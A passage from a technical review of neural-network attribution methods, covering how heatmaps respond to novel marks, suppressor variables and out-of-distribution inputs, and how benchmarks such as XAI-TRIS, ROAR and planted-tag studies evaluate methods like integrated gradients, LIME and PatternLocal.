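Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, worked out how large the response is for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative. They trained only the weights into the hidden layer. Their result also covers combinations of inputs, such as the difference between two pixels. If the two pixels were equal in every training image, a test image in which they differ is new to the model in the same way as a lit pixel in a black corner.

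Suppose ℓ of the d directions in the input space never varied during training, and k of the m neurons are active for a given image. Melamed and colleagues show that the gradient in the unvaried directions then has a length between √(kℓ/(2md)) and √(2kℓ/(md)), with a probability that approaches 1 as ℓ grows. If half of the directions never varied and half of the neurons are active, these bounds are about 0.35 and 0.71. Weight decay shrinks the upper bound by the same factor as the individual weights.

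They also prove that, under further assumptions, a small change in one unvaried direction can flip the model's prediction for any image like those in training. But this direction has to be chosen using the model's weights, which is not how serial numbers are designed. To a first approximation, a change in a random unvaried direction moves the output by only about 1/√ℓ as much as the worst change of the same size, where ℓ is the number of unvaried directions. With 10,000 such directions, that is one hundredth. The theorem therefore shows that a network can respond strongly to a feature absent from training, but not whether it responds strongly to a typical new mark.

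Real images usually vary in every direction, though in many directions the variation is close to zero. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 3,072 values each, Melamed and colleagues find that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance. For the remaining directions, He and colleagues show that the time gradient descent needs is inversely proportional to the variance along each direction.

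Suppose the scanner printed its serial number on 5 of the 6,720 training scans, with a brightness of 0.8. The variance of a pixel in the serial number is then about 0.0005. In a linear model with squared error and the training settings above, 10,500 steps move that pixel's weight only about a fifth of the way from its random start to the value that fits best. The weight of a feature that the model has seen a few times can therefore be almost as unconstrained as that of a feature it has never seen.

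### Extreme values

Here the model did learn the weight, but at test time the weight multiplies a value far from any in the training data. The suppressor x₂ in the earlier two-feature example had a weight of −0.71. If its sensor breaks and reads 10, integrated gradients gives x₂ a score of −7.1, more than ten times its usual score, while the gradient score stays at −0.71.

A ReLU network behaves similarly because its output is exactly linear far enough in any one direction, so its integrated-gradients scores usually keep growing with the size of the input. The broken sensor's high score is useful to an engineer, who would want to know that one faulty reading determines the prediction, but it does not mean that the sensor carries information about the target.

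Extreme values matter less for photographs because file formats limit how bright a pixel can be, so a white stamp is no brighter than a white cloud.

### New patterns in a convolutional network

The zero-input derivation does not apply to the first layer of a convolutional network, because that layer uses the same small filters at every position in the picture. In the watermark models of Clark and colleagues, a first-layer filter covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, so it has 27 weights and applies them at about 16,000 positions in each picture. Even if one corner were black in every training picture, the other positions would still train the filter.

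A filter that responds to vertical edges, for instance, might subtract the left column of its 3 × 3 window from the right column. Where fur changes in brightness by 0.1, its response is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. At the edge of a stamp that is 0.8 brighter than its surroundings, the response is 2.4, or eight times as large. Although the training images contained fur and no stamps, the filter responds to both because its response depends only on contrast.

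Deeper layers combine these responses over wider but still small areas. With the filter and pooling sizes that Clark and colleagues report for their watermark models, a neuron at the end of the convolutional layers depends on a patch at most 22 pixels wide. Their watermark has 1,983 pixels, about four times as many as fit in such a patch, so no neuron in these layers receives the whole watermark. Each neuron receives strokes and corners, many of which probably resemble fragments of whiskers, collars and furniture.

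The argument so far is arithmetic, but the next step, that a strong filter response leads to a high attribution score, is a conjecture. The later layers could give stamp-like strokes little weight or let their effects cancel. The conjecture is plausible for layer-wise relevance propagation, which assigns more relevance to larger contributions. It also makes novelty hard to distinguish from salience. If a new stamp scores high because its edges are sharp, an equally sharp edge on a familiar object should score about as high, and the stamp's novelty adds nothing to its score.

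Novelty can still have its own effect higher up in the network. Suppose a neuron outputs zero for every training image, and the stamp is the first input to activate it. Its outgoing weights received zero input throughout training, so they are as random as the corner pixel's weight, by the same derivation applied one layer up. How many such neurons a real network has, and whether stamps activate them, are empirical questions. Melamed and colleagues leave convolutional networks to future work.

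### Training may teach the model to ignore a mark

In the explanations so far, novelty raises a feature's score, but it is also possible that familiarity lowers it. If stamps appear equally often in both classes during training, responding to them only adds noise to the network's predictions, so training favors suppressing that response. A network trained without stamps has not learned this suppression and responds to a stamp's edges as it would to any others, so a new stamp would score higher.

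We can derive this for the linear model. Suppose the serial number now appears on half of the training scans in each class and is unrelated to everything else in the scan. A pixel in the number is 0 or 0.8 with equal probability, so its variance is 0.16. Its best weight is zero, and with squared error and the same learning rate and momentum, its weight halves about every 80 steps, whatever its initial value. That is less than one pass through the data, whereas weight decay alone leaves 59% of the initial weight after a hundred passes.

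The result changes if the mark covers part of the object and acts as a suppressor, because training may then increase the mark's weight. Clark and colleagues write that a model trained on balanced data is "better positioned to remove or ignore watermarks", but the two should look different on a heatmap. A model can ignore a mark without responding to it, but it has to respond to the mark to remove it, and attribution methods tend to credit that response. Balanced training could therefore lower the score of a mark on the background and raise the score of one on the animal's face.

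For deep networks, damping remains a conjecture. A convolutional network cannot simply switch off its edge filters, because it needs them to recognize animals. It could more easily damp a stamp that is always in the same place, by lowering the weights for that place in its final, fully connected layers. In the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, models trained without the watermark gave it the highest scores. This result is consistent with both damping and a random response from neurons that training never used.

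### How attributions change on unfamiliar images

Researchers have studied the related problem of detecting *out-of-distribution* inputs, which differ substantially from the training data, before anyone relies on the model's predictions for them. *GAIA* (2023) detects these inputs using attribution gradients, which are the slopes of a class score with respect to the values inside the network's layers.

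In a network trained on CIFAR-10, unfamiliar images produced far fewer slopes of exactly zero than familiar ones, and their average slopes per channel had more outliers. Both differences were larger in deeper layers. One version of the detector therefore measures the share of non-zero slopes in each channel and combines the channels into a single number. The other does the same with average slopes.

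Researchers often compare such detectors by their false positive rate, the share of unfamiliar images they wrongly accept when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. *GAIA* reports that counting non-zero slopes reduced this rate by 23.10% on CIFAR-10 and by 45.41% on CIFAR-100, a version with a hundred classes, compared with other methods that need no retraining. This is good evidence that a network's gradients differ between familiar and unfamiliar images.

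The theoretical explanation is weaker. *GAIA* proves that a variable gets no attribution if its slope is zero everywhere in the analysis. A zero slope at the test image alone does not guarantee this, as the earlier example of a function that rises and then stays flat shows. The proof also does not show why unfamiliar images should have fewer zero slopes. *GAIA* explains this by the model's uncertainty, but that explanation is a conjecture.

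These results also do not show that new marks attract attribution, because the unfamiliar images were entire pictures from other collections, such as house numbers and textures, rather than familiar pictures with something added. If non-zero slopes spread over the whole picture, attribution might become more diffuse. A stamp could then receive more attribution in absolute terms but a smaller share of the total.

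### Novel inputs created by the explanation itself

Some attribution methods produce unfamiliar inputs even when the test image is ordinary. *Occlusion*, for example, covers part of a picture with a grey square and scores that part by how far the class score falls. But the square has sharp edges of its own, and the model may never have seen one. The score is therefore the sum of two effects:

f(x) − f(x_masked) = [f(x) − f(x_without)] + [f(x_without) − f(x_masked)]

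Here x_without is a natural picture of the same scene without the covered feature. Suppose the model's output is 0.9 for a horse picture with a stamp, 0.8 for the same picture without the stamp, and 0.5 for the picture with a grey square over the stamp. Occlusion gives the stamp an attribution of 0.4, of which 0.1 is due to the stamp and 0.3 to the square. We can separate the two only because we have the picture without the stamp, and there is usually no natural picture of the same horse without its head.

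Integrated gradients has a similar problem with its baseline. By completeness, its scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), so they depend on the baseline output F(x′). If the baseline is a completely black image and the training data contained none, nothing in training directly determined that output. Two models could agree on every photograph and still give the black image 0.1 and 0.6. For a photograph that both score at 0.9, the pixel scores would then sum to 0.8 for one model and 0.3 for the other. Marginal SHAP creates unfamiliar inputs by combining values from different cases, which can produce a patient whose blood pressure does not fit their age.

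However, this cannot fully explain why watermarks are highlighted. The plain gradient, deconvolution and layer-wise relevance propagation process only the actual test image, so any high scores they give watermarks must have another cause.

Faithfulness tests, which also delete pixels, have the same difficulty. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2018) proposed *remove and retrain* (ROAR), which deletes the highest-scoring pixels from the whole dataset and trains five new models on what is left, for each method and level of deletion. In a test on artificial data, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the inputs had been deleted, when the deletions reached the informative features. By 2021 the problem was well enough known that Hase and colleagues named it in a paper's title, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for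 Feature Importance Explanations*.

Retraining makes the deletions familiar to the model, but it can also make them informative. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained model can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If an attribution method outlines a horse and we blank out exactly those pixels, the blank region keeps the horse's shape, and the model can learn to classify the image from that shape.

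Retraining results can also be hard to interpret. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), deleting pixels in the order given by integrated gradients did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 until 70% of them were gone. Integrated gradients may have ranked the pixels badly, or the remaining pixels may have contained enough of the same information.

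In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues offered a more specific explanation for poor results under ROAR. Pixels can have large negative scores because they support a competing class more strongly than the predicted one. ROAR deletes the highest-scoring pixels first, so these pixels remain, and the new model can learn from them. When Cai and colleagues retrained on only the top-scoring 10% of features, accuracy was more than 20% higher than under ROAR with the same share deleted. When they ranked features by absolute score and deleted the top 90%, accuracy was 6% lower than with random deletion. Both results suggest that integrated gradients, the method they tested in this comparison, had identified relevant features.

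Retraining still replaces the model that the scores were meant to explain. Cai and colleagues therefore also propose a test that retrains only the final classification layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, it runs about 100 times faster than full retraining and stays closer to the original model. However, the earlier layers were not trained on pictures with most of their pixels blanked out, so they still respond to the blanks as they would to any other new pattern. The final layer can only partly correct for this.

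## Simulated data with a known answer

Deletion tests are hard to interpret partly because nobody knows which pixels of a photograph should score high. With simulated data, researchers decide which pixels depend on the target, so they can measure how much attribution goes to other pixels. They also decide how the noise in different pixels is related, which determines whether the data contains suppressors.

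### Linear images with a planted distractor

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, built images of 8 × 8 pixels from three parts:

x = λ₁·a·y + λ₂·d·ρ + λ₃·η

The class y is −1 or +1. The signal pattern a is fixed, with one blob in the upper left and one in the lower left. The distractor ρ is a random number unrelated to the class, and its pattern d has blobs in the upper left and upper right. The noise η has random correlations between pixels.

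The upper left corner therefore contains both the signal and the distractor, the lower left only the signal, and the upper right only the distractor. A model can take ρ from the upper right and subtract it from the upper left, which makes the upper right a suppressor. Any attribution in the right half of the image is a false positive.

Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained logistic regression models on them. At the highest strength, the signal's weight, λ₁, was 0.08 and the distractor's weight was 0.46, almost six times as large, yet the models were nearly always right.

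The main metric was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel gets a higher absolute score than a randomly chosen non-signal pixel. Guessing gives 0.5. LIME and two versions of permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation did moderately well. The activation pattern, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution came close to 1 at the highest signal strength. The SHAP version tested accounts for correlations between features, so its moderate result fits the earlier calculation in which conditional SHAP only halved the suppressor's score.

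In the example maps, permutation importance and layer-wise relevance propagation gave more importance to the upper right corner, which has no information about the class, than to the lower left, which has signal and no distractor.

This is good evidence that the theory applies to fitted models with 64 features as well as to optimal models with two. However, every dataset contained the distractor and correlated noise, so the experiment can rank the methods but cannot show how much of each method's error would remain without suppressors.

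### White noise against smooth noise

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, added that comparison and moved to non-linear tasks. Their images have 64 × 64 pixels, with 40,000 images per dataset, and the signal is a tetromino, a shape made of four squares. The model has to distinguish a T from an L in four tasks:

- In the linear task, a T appears near the top left for one class, or an L near the bottom right for the other.
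- In the multiplicative task, the shapes are in the same places but scale the background instead of adding to it.
- In the rigid-body task, the shape can be anywhere, in any of four rotations.
- In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes. In one class they have the same sign, both added to the background or both subtracted, and in the other class they have opposite signs.

In every task except the multiplicative one, each image is α times the shape plus (1 − α) times a background. The background is white noise with independent pixels, the same noise smoothed with a Gaussian filter 10 pixels wide, or a greyscale photograph from ImageNet.

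With white noise, a pixel outside the shape contains no information about the class or about the noise inside the shape, so an optimal model ignores it. When the noise is smoothed, the noise in two pixels at distance r has a correlation of about exp(−r²/400), which is 0.96 at 4 pixels. If a model makes the best estimate of the noise in a pixel inside the shape from one neighbour 4 pixels away outside it, subtracting that estimate removes about 92% of the noise variance. This makes the neighbour a suppressor, since it still contains no information about the class. If a method puts more attribution outside the shape when the background is smooth, suppression is an obvious possible cause.

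Clark and colleagues trained a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, and applied sixteen attribution methods to test images that every suitable model classified correctly. One of their scores is importance mass accuracy, the share of total attribution that falls on the shape. In the XOR task the two shapes cover about an eighth of the image before a slight blur, so a uniform map would score roughly 0.125. Another score is based on the *earth mover's distance*, which measures how far the attribution would have to be moved, like a pile of sand, to match the shape. This score penalizes a false positive in the far corner much more than one next to the shape.

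Most methods did worse with smooth noise than with white noise, most clearly in importance mass accuracy on the rigid-body task. With smooth noise, a Laplace filter, which detects edges without using a model, beat nearly every attribution method in the rigid-body and XOR tasks.

Explanation quality also depended on the type of model. In the rigid-body task with smooth noise, it differed greatly between the fully connected network, which was 99.5% accurate, and the convolutional network, which was 100% accurate. The heatmap therefore depends on the model as well as on the suppressors in the data, because two accurate models can use suppressors to different degrees.

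The XOR task's answer key is flawed. Clark and colleagues say the shape pixels meet the definition used for the linear images, which requires an important pixel to depend statistically on the class. But in both classes, the T and the L are each added to half of the images and subtracted from the other half, so each pixel is independent of the class. A method that strictly satisfied the statistical association property would give every pixel zero importance and fail the task.

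### What else changes with the background

Clark and colleagues chose α separately for each task and background, so that the models reached at least 80% accuracy. The signal strength therefore changed together with the noise:

| Task and model | α, white noise | Accuracy | α, smooth noise | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear task, linear model | 0.03 | 89.7% | 0.02 | 100.0% |
| Multiplicative task, convolutional network | 0.64 | 100.0% | 0.04 | 98.5% |
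| Rigid-body task, convolutional network | 0.575 | 100.0% | 0.375 | 100.0% |
| XOR task, convolutional network | 0.1 | 100.0% | 0.1 | 100.0% |

The first row is evidence that the models use suppressors. With smooth noise, the linear model's accuracy rose from about 90% to 100%, even though it had a third less signal. The pixels inside a shape nearly all contain the same signal, so subtracting one from another would remove the signal along with the noise. To cancel the noise and keep the signal, the model has to use pixels outside the shape.

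However, the same table makes the drop in explanation quality harder to interpret, because a weaker shape might produce a worse heatmap even without suppressors. XOR is the cleanest comparison because α and accuracy are the same in both conditions, although a difference in difficulty could go undetected when accuracy is near 100%.

Smoothing also turns the fine grain of white noise into soft blobs about as large as the tetrominoes. A method that multiplies each weight by the pixel's value, as integrated gradients does with a baseline of zero, will produce blobs in its heatmap because the input has blobs. The shape's outline also becomes the only sharp edge in the picture, which helps the Laplace filter. The filter does not use the model, so its improvement cannot be due to suppression. Part of the difference between the two backgrounds is therefore due to salience.

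A later experiment removed the difference in α by holding it at 0.2 in the XOR task. It mixed the two kinds of noise, with weight β on the smooth noise and 1 − β on the white noise. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* reports that every method except the one it introduces got worse as β rose from 0 to 1. But if both kinds of noise have the same strength, the variance of the mixture is proportional to β² + (1 − β)², so it falls to half its initial value at β = 0.5 and then rises again. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore changes with β, although it is the same at β = 0 and β = 1.

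### Lesions in brain scans, and text

Oliveira and colleagues replaced the artificial backgrounds with real anatomy in a benchmark published in 2024. It has 7,500 slices of 128 × 128 pixels, made from 1,007 brain scans of healthy adults. Each slice contains three to five artificial lesions, either all compact or all irregular, and the model had to tell which kind they were. Compactness is 4πA/p², where A is the lesion's area and p is its perimeter, so a circle has a compactness of 1. Compact lesions had values of at least 0.8 and irregular ones at most 0.4.

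This design has less room for suppression than it may seem. According to the recipe in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, each image is

X = B(1 − L) + 0.5·L

where B is the original slice and L is 1 inside a lesion and 0 outside. Inside a lesion, B disappears from the formula, so there is no brain tissue left whose variation the model could cancel. Surrounding tissue may still help the model distinguish lesions from normal structures of similar brightness. But the benchmark has no version with an uncorrelated background, so a false positive could come from suppression or from an ordinary weakness of the method.

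GECOBench, a text benchmark that Wilming, Dox and colleagues released in 2024, contains each sentence in a male and a female version. The words that differ between the versions are the known answer when a model classifies the sentences by gender. Like the lesion data, the benchmark can be used to count false attributions, but it was not designed to show how many of them are due to suppressors.

### Methods that estimate patterns from the training data

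The activation pattern assigns zero to a suppressor if the model is linear and optimal. Kindermans and colleagues extended it to neural networks in 2018. Their *PatternNet* estimates a pattern for every neuron that describes how the neuron's inputs vary with its output across the training data. It then works backwards through the network as the gradient method does, but with these patterns in place of the weights. *PatternAttribution* uses the patterns to assign shares of the output. Both methods need the training data and access to the network's internals.

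Both methods had near-perfect results on the linear images of Wilming and colleagues. In XAI-TRIS, they did well on the linear task and better than all other methods on XOR. They did worse on the rigid-body task than on tasks where the shape stays in one place, probably because a pattern summarizes many training images, which blurs a shape that moves around.

The good results also have a limitation. Wilming and colleagues noticed that the map for a single image closely matched the average map over all images and barely resembled the image itself. Clark and colleagues likewise found that the methods tend to recover the shapes of both classes. Each image in the linear task contains only one shape, but the answer key marks both places as important because a missing L is as informative as a T. The benchmark therefore rewards a map that is almost the same for every image. Such a map shows where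 the classes differ in general, which is of little use to someone asking why the model misclassified a particular image.

*PatternGAM*, introduced by Clark and colleagues in 2025, applies the idea to generalized additive models, whose output is a sum of one curve per feature. Martin and Haufe summarize PatternGAM, the activation pattern and PatternLocal as refitting each feature to the target by itself. This fit is flat for a pure suppressor, so the feature gets no importance. It is also flat for both features in XOR, but this does less harm here than elsewhere, because a sum of separate curves cannot learn XOR anyway.

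### PatternLocal

*PatternLocal*, which Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen introduced in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, corrects one explanation at a time. It starts with the weights w of a local linear model, such as the one LIME fits. It then applies this linear model to real training examples and computes

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

where ỹ = w·x is the linear model's output and λ is a small constant for stability. Training examples that resemble the input count more in the covariance and variance. The formula uses ỹ instead of the true class because the aim is to explain the model.

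Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate it with an XOR problem that includes a suppressor:

x₁ = s₁ + d
x₂ = s₂ − d
x₃ = d

The target is the sign of s₁·s₂, which a perfect model computes as (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). If s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −1, the slopes for x₁, x₂ and x₃ are −1, 2 and 3, so the gradient method ranks the suppressor, x₃, first. PatternLocal gives scores proportional to −1, 2 and 0.

The zero depends on the assumption that local weighting leaves the covariances unchanged. Gjølbye and colleagues state the result for any local weighting, but they derive it with the covariances of the whole dataset, and giving more weight to similar examples changes those covariances. Suppose s₁, s₂ and d are independent Gaussian variables with a standard deviation of 1, and the weights follow a Gaussian curve with a width of 3 around the input. The scores are then proportional to −0.69, 1.59 and 0.23. With a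 width of 1 they are proportional to −0.25, 0.75 and 0.50, so the suppressor outranks x₁. As the width approaches zero, PatternLocal turns into the gradient it was meant to correct. A user therefore has to trade off how local the explanation is against how well it removes suppressors.

Gjølbye and colleagues chose the width that brought the heatmaps closest to the answer key on separate validation images. This tuning isn't possible outside a simulation, where there is no answer key. They tuned LIME and a few other methods the same way, but PatternLocal had more settings to tune than any of them, and plain gradients had none.

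With this tuning, PatternLocal clearly beat all other methods on the XOR task and on the rigid-body task with white noise. On the rigid-body task with smooth noise, it beat the other attribution methods but did no better than the edge filters, and sometimes did worse.

The results on the brain scans depend on how one evaluates them. Gjølbye and colleagues divided each slice into *superpixels*, small patches of similar brightness, and PatternLocal and LIME scored whole patches. In the table, lower numbers are better, and "strong scores" are those above 0.9 on a scale normalized to a maximum of 1.

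| Method | Distance, all scores | Share outside lesions, all scores | Distance, strong scores | Share outside lesions, strong scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.102 | 90% | 0.158 | 55% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 96% | 0.185 | 100% |

PatternLocal is barely better than LIME and worse than the edge filter when all scores are counted. Gjølbye and colleagues argue that people look only at the strongest scores, and PatternLocal has the smallest earth mover's distance when only those are counted. Even so, 83% of its strong attribution falls outside the lesions, compared with 54% for integrated gradients, whose results vary widely from slice to slice. Patches that overlap the edge of a lesion account for some of the attribution outside the lesions.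 The paper's claim that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks does not fit these numbers.

PatternLocal also requires each feature to mean roughly the same thing across training examples. Gjølbye and colleagues expect this to hold for standardized medical scans but perhaps not for ordinary photographs, where a horse can stand anywhere in the frame.

### Whitening the inputs

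Suppression requires correlated features, so one could remove the correlations before training. *Whitening* is a linear transformation that makes features uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested four whitening methods and a related transformation, partial regression, on an 8 × 8 version of XAI-TRIS with smooth noise. Partial regression replaces each pixel with the part of it that cannot be predicted from the other pixels. They trained new models on the transformed images and applied sixteen attribution methods.

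Three of the transformations brought explanation quality almost back to its level with white noise, averaged over tasks and attribution methods. These three differ mainly in how they scale the data, so their similar results are not independent evidence. Partial regression and Cholesky whitening, which processes the pixels in a fixed order, helped less. The gains also differed considerably between attribution methods.

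Clark and colleagues then applied the transformations to the earlier example of one informative feature and one suppressor, and the ranking reversed. Only partial regression gave the suppressor a weight of zero.

The earlier numbers for that example, with a noise correlation of 0.8, help to explain why. *Sphering*, one of the three successful transformations, replaces x₂ with −0.32x₁ + 1.64x₂. The new feature contains some of x₁, so it is associated with the target and is no longer a suppressor. The best weights for the two new features are proportional to their covariances with the target, 0.82 and −0.32. This proportionality holds for any linear model fitted by least squares to fully whitened data, so none of the new features is a pure suppressor. But a heatmap shows the −0.32 in the place of the original x₂, which by itself carries no information about the target.

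Partial regression replaces x₁ with x₁ − 1.01x₂. This is already the best model's output, up to a constant, so a second feature would not improve the model. The suppressor still influences the prediction, but through the preprocessing instead of the model. If the sensor for x₂ fails, the prediction changes as much as before, even though the attribution score for x₂ is zero.

Cholesky whitening only rescales the first feature, and removes from each later feature whatever the earlier ones predict. Clark and colleagues put x₁ first, and the suppressor, x₂, kept a non-zero weight. If x₂ came first, its weight would be exactly zero. But choosing that order requires knowing which feature is the suppressor, which the explanation was supposed to identify.

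Clark and colleagues conclude that whitening offers no general protection. If there are more independent sources of signal and noise than features, whitening has to mix informative and uninformative components. It also removes only linear relationships. And because it requires training a new model, it cannot be used to explain a model that is already in use.

### cc-Shapley

The causal version of Shapley values needs a causal graph instead of a transformed input. Martin and Haufe prove that this version assigns zero to any feature with no open path to the target in the graph. Intervening on a variable deletes the arrows that point into it, and deleting arrows cannot open a closed path.

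They also simulated 3,000 random linear causal models with eight features each and examined how accounting for a second feature changed the importance of the first. When the second feature was mainly a collider between the first feature and the target, observing it usually changed the first feature's coefficient considerably, while setting it by intervention left the coefficient unchanged. An algorithm inferred the causal graphs from the data, so no expert had to supply them here. But the algorithm assumes linear relationships and non-Gaussian noise, and they built the simulation to have both.

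cc-Shapley has no results on any of the image benchmarks and is unlikely to get any, because even in an 8 × 8 image, each pixel has 2⁶³ (about nine quintillion) sets of other pixels to consider.

### How much suppression natural data contains

The designers of all these benchmarks chose how strong to make the suppressors. Wilming and colleagues made the distractor almost six times as strong as the signal, and Clark, Wilming and Haufe smoothed their noise until pixels 4 apart had a correlation of 0.96. The experiments show that fitted models use suppressors this strong and that common attribution methods highlight them, but they can't show how often a photograph or a patient record contains anything similar. As in the two-feature example, a weakly correlated suppressor may add little accuracy and still be visible in the heatmap.

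The ImageNet backgrounds in XAI-TRIS are closer to natural data because their correlations come from real photographs. In the example maps, the fully connected network's explanations tended to highlight the background. But Clark and colleagues still added the shape to the photograph, so each pixel under the shape was a sum of the two. In a real photograph, a horse hides the grass behind it, so the pixels on the horse contain no grass for the model to subtract. The neighbouring grass can act as a suppressor only through something that affects both the horse and the grass, such as the lighting.

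The additive formula is more realistic for brain recordings, where each sensor picks up a mixture of sources. In photographs, it fits haze, glare and window reflections, and roughly fits a translucent watermark, which changes the pixels under it without hiding them.

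## Real images with planted features: false alarms on marks the model never saw

Researchers who plant a feature in natural photographs know part of the correct attribution in advance. They paste an object or a tag into the pictures, choose which classes get it during training, and check whether its attribution matches its role. The best-known studies of this kind date from 2019 to 2022. They used convolutional or fully connected image models, so the numbers may differ for newer designs.

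If attribution methods respond to novelty, they should highlight planted features that the model never saw in training. But researchers can recognize this as a false alarm only if they know what the model relies on.

### Finding out what the model relies on

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, put every bird in their training set on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. A small convolutional network trained on these images classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, to compare the maps from fifteen attribution methods with an ideal map that highlights only the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08. They concluded that attribution can reveal this kind of shortcut.

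Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, objected to the ideal map because a network they trained on the same data was also highly accurate on the animals alone. A map that gives the animals no attribution is therefore not clearly correct. As in the horse case, there is also no comparison with a network that did not learn the shortcut. A map for such a network might highlight the bamboo too, since bamboo is full of sharp edges.

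Zhou and colleagues designed a dataset to force a network to use the planted feature. They collected photographs of easily confused bird species and randomly labeled each one positive or negative with equal probability. Then they altered only the positive pictures, by adding a watermark, blur or noise, dimming the center, or shifting the colors of a stripe. Because the species no longer predicts the label, a network that is right much more than half the time must have learned to detect the alteration.

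They trained 100 networks, and 70 of them were more than 95% accurate. For these networks, they expected nearly all attribution to fall in the region where the alteration could appear. No method consistently came close. Gradient SHAP did best, placing 69% of its attribution in the region on average when the region covered 40% of the picture. A map that spread attribution evenly would have scored 40%.

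Pixels outside the region can contribute to the network's accuracy as suppressors, although Zhou and colleagues say they cannot. Suppose the network has to decide whether someone dimmed the center of a photograph. The center could also be dark because of a dark bird or an overcast day, and the brightness of the surroundings helps to tell these causes apart. The surroundings then act as a suppressor, so some of the missing 31% may describe the network correctly.

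This design is good at detecting missed features. It does not test novelty, because every network had seen the alteration in training.

### A pasted dog that changes nothing

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, looked for features that get too much credit. They cut out ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, and pasted them into ten kinds of scene to make 100,000 pictures in which every combination was equally common. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. For the scene network, the object is a balanced feature, and removing it raised accuracy slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. A good attribution method should therefore give the object a much higher score for the object network than for the scene network.

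TCAV and GradCAM separated the networks best. TCAV scores a whole concept, such as "dog", instead of single pixels. GradCAM scores coarse regions using the network's last convolutional layer.

Yang and Kim also trained ten scene networks that differed in how many of the ten scene classes had a dog in every picture. When only the bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy on those pictures from 97% to 78%. When all ten classes had dogs, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. TCAV and GradCAM scores followed this trend closely, while the scores of other methods changed much less. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient method that discards negative values at every layer, showed the dog's edges regardless of what the network had learned.

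The series has no network trained without dogs, which would have shown how much attribution a new dog receives. Yang and Kim trained one on the plain scenes but used it for a different test. They pasted in a dog and adjusted its pixels slightly until the network's output was almost the same as without the dog. Then they compared how much attribution that region received with and without the dog. Every method except GradCAM and the plain gradient gave the region much more attribution with the dog in over 80% of pictures.

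This is the earliest of these results to bear directly on novelty, but there are problems with reading it that way. First, the network had been pretrained on ImageNet, which contains more than a hundred dog breeds, so dogs were new to the task but not to the network. Second, the dog's designers had tuned it to this network, so it was not a typical new mark.

The third problem is that Yang and Kim kept only positive scores. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, so its scores for the whole picture must add up to almost the same total with and without the dog. But if some parts of the dog raise a class score by 3 and others lower it by 3, the dog still appears on the map with a score of 3 even though it has no net effect.

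Yang and Kim also suggest that training with a feature in every class makes the network's slopes for that feature small. This damping would make a familiar mark score lower than a new one. They offer the idea as an intuition, and their tests cannot confirm it because they used different measures for the familiar objects and the new dog.

### The false-alarm measure

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, compared networks trained with and without a planted signal. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds. The network sorted the hand X-rays into five age groups, and they pasted a hospital tag reading "MGH" on the training X-rays of children before puberty. In other versions, the signal was a stripe pattern or a blurred background.

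They checked each network with a *spurious score*. They took untagged pictures that the network had assigned to other classes, added the tag, and measured what percentage moved to the tagged class. They called a network spurious if more than 85% moved, and normal if less than 10% moved for every class and all three signals.

Their *false-alarm measure* is the SSIM between a normal network's map and a spurious network's map for the same tagged picture. A high value means that someone could wrongly conclude from the normal network's map that the network relies on the tag. A variant compares the normal network's map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

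The normal network is the critical control because it had no chance to learn that the tag predicts a class. Suppose the tag gets 30% of the attribution in the spurious network and 25% in the normal one. Then a network that never learned the shortcut produces most of the same highlight. Without this comparison, we would take the whole 30% as a sign of the shortcut.

The table shows how closely each map resembled the ideal map. The first number in each cell is for the spurious network and the second is for the normal one.

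| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture. In the hand X-rays, learning the shortcut raised the similarity to the ideal map by 0.09 to 0.21. For dog breeds the difference was at most 0.07, and the plain gradient map was more similar to the ideal map when the network did not use the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that all four methods seem to attribute importance to the tag even when the network does not rely on it.

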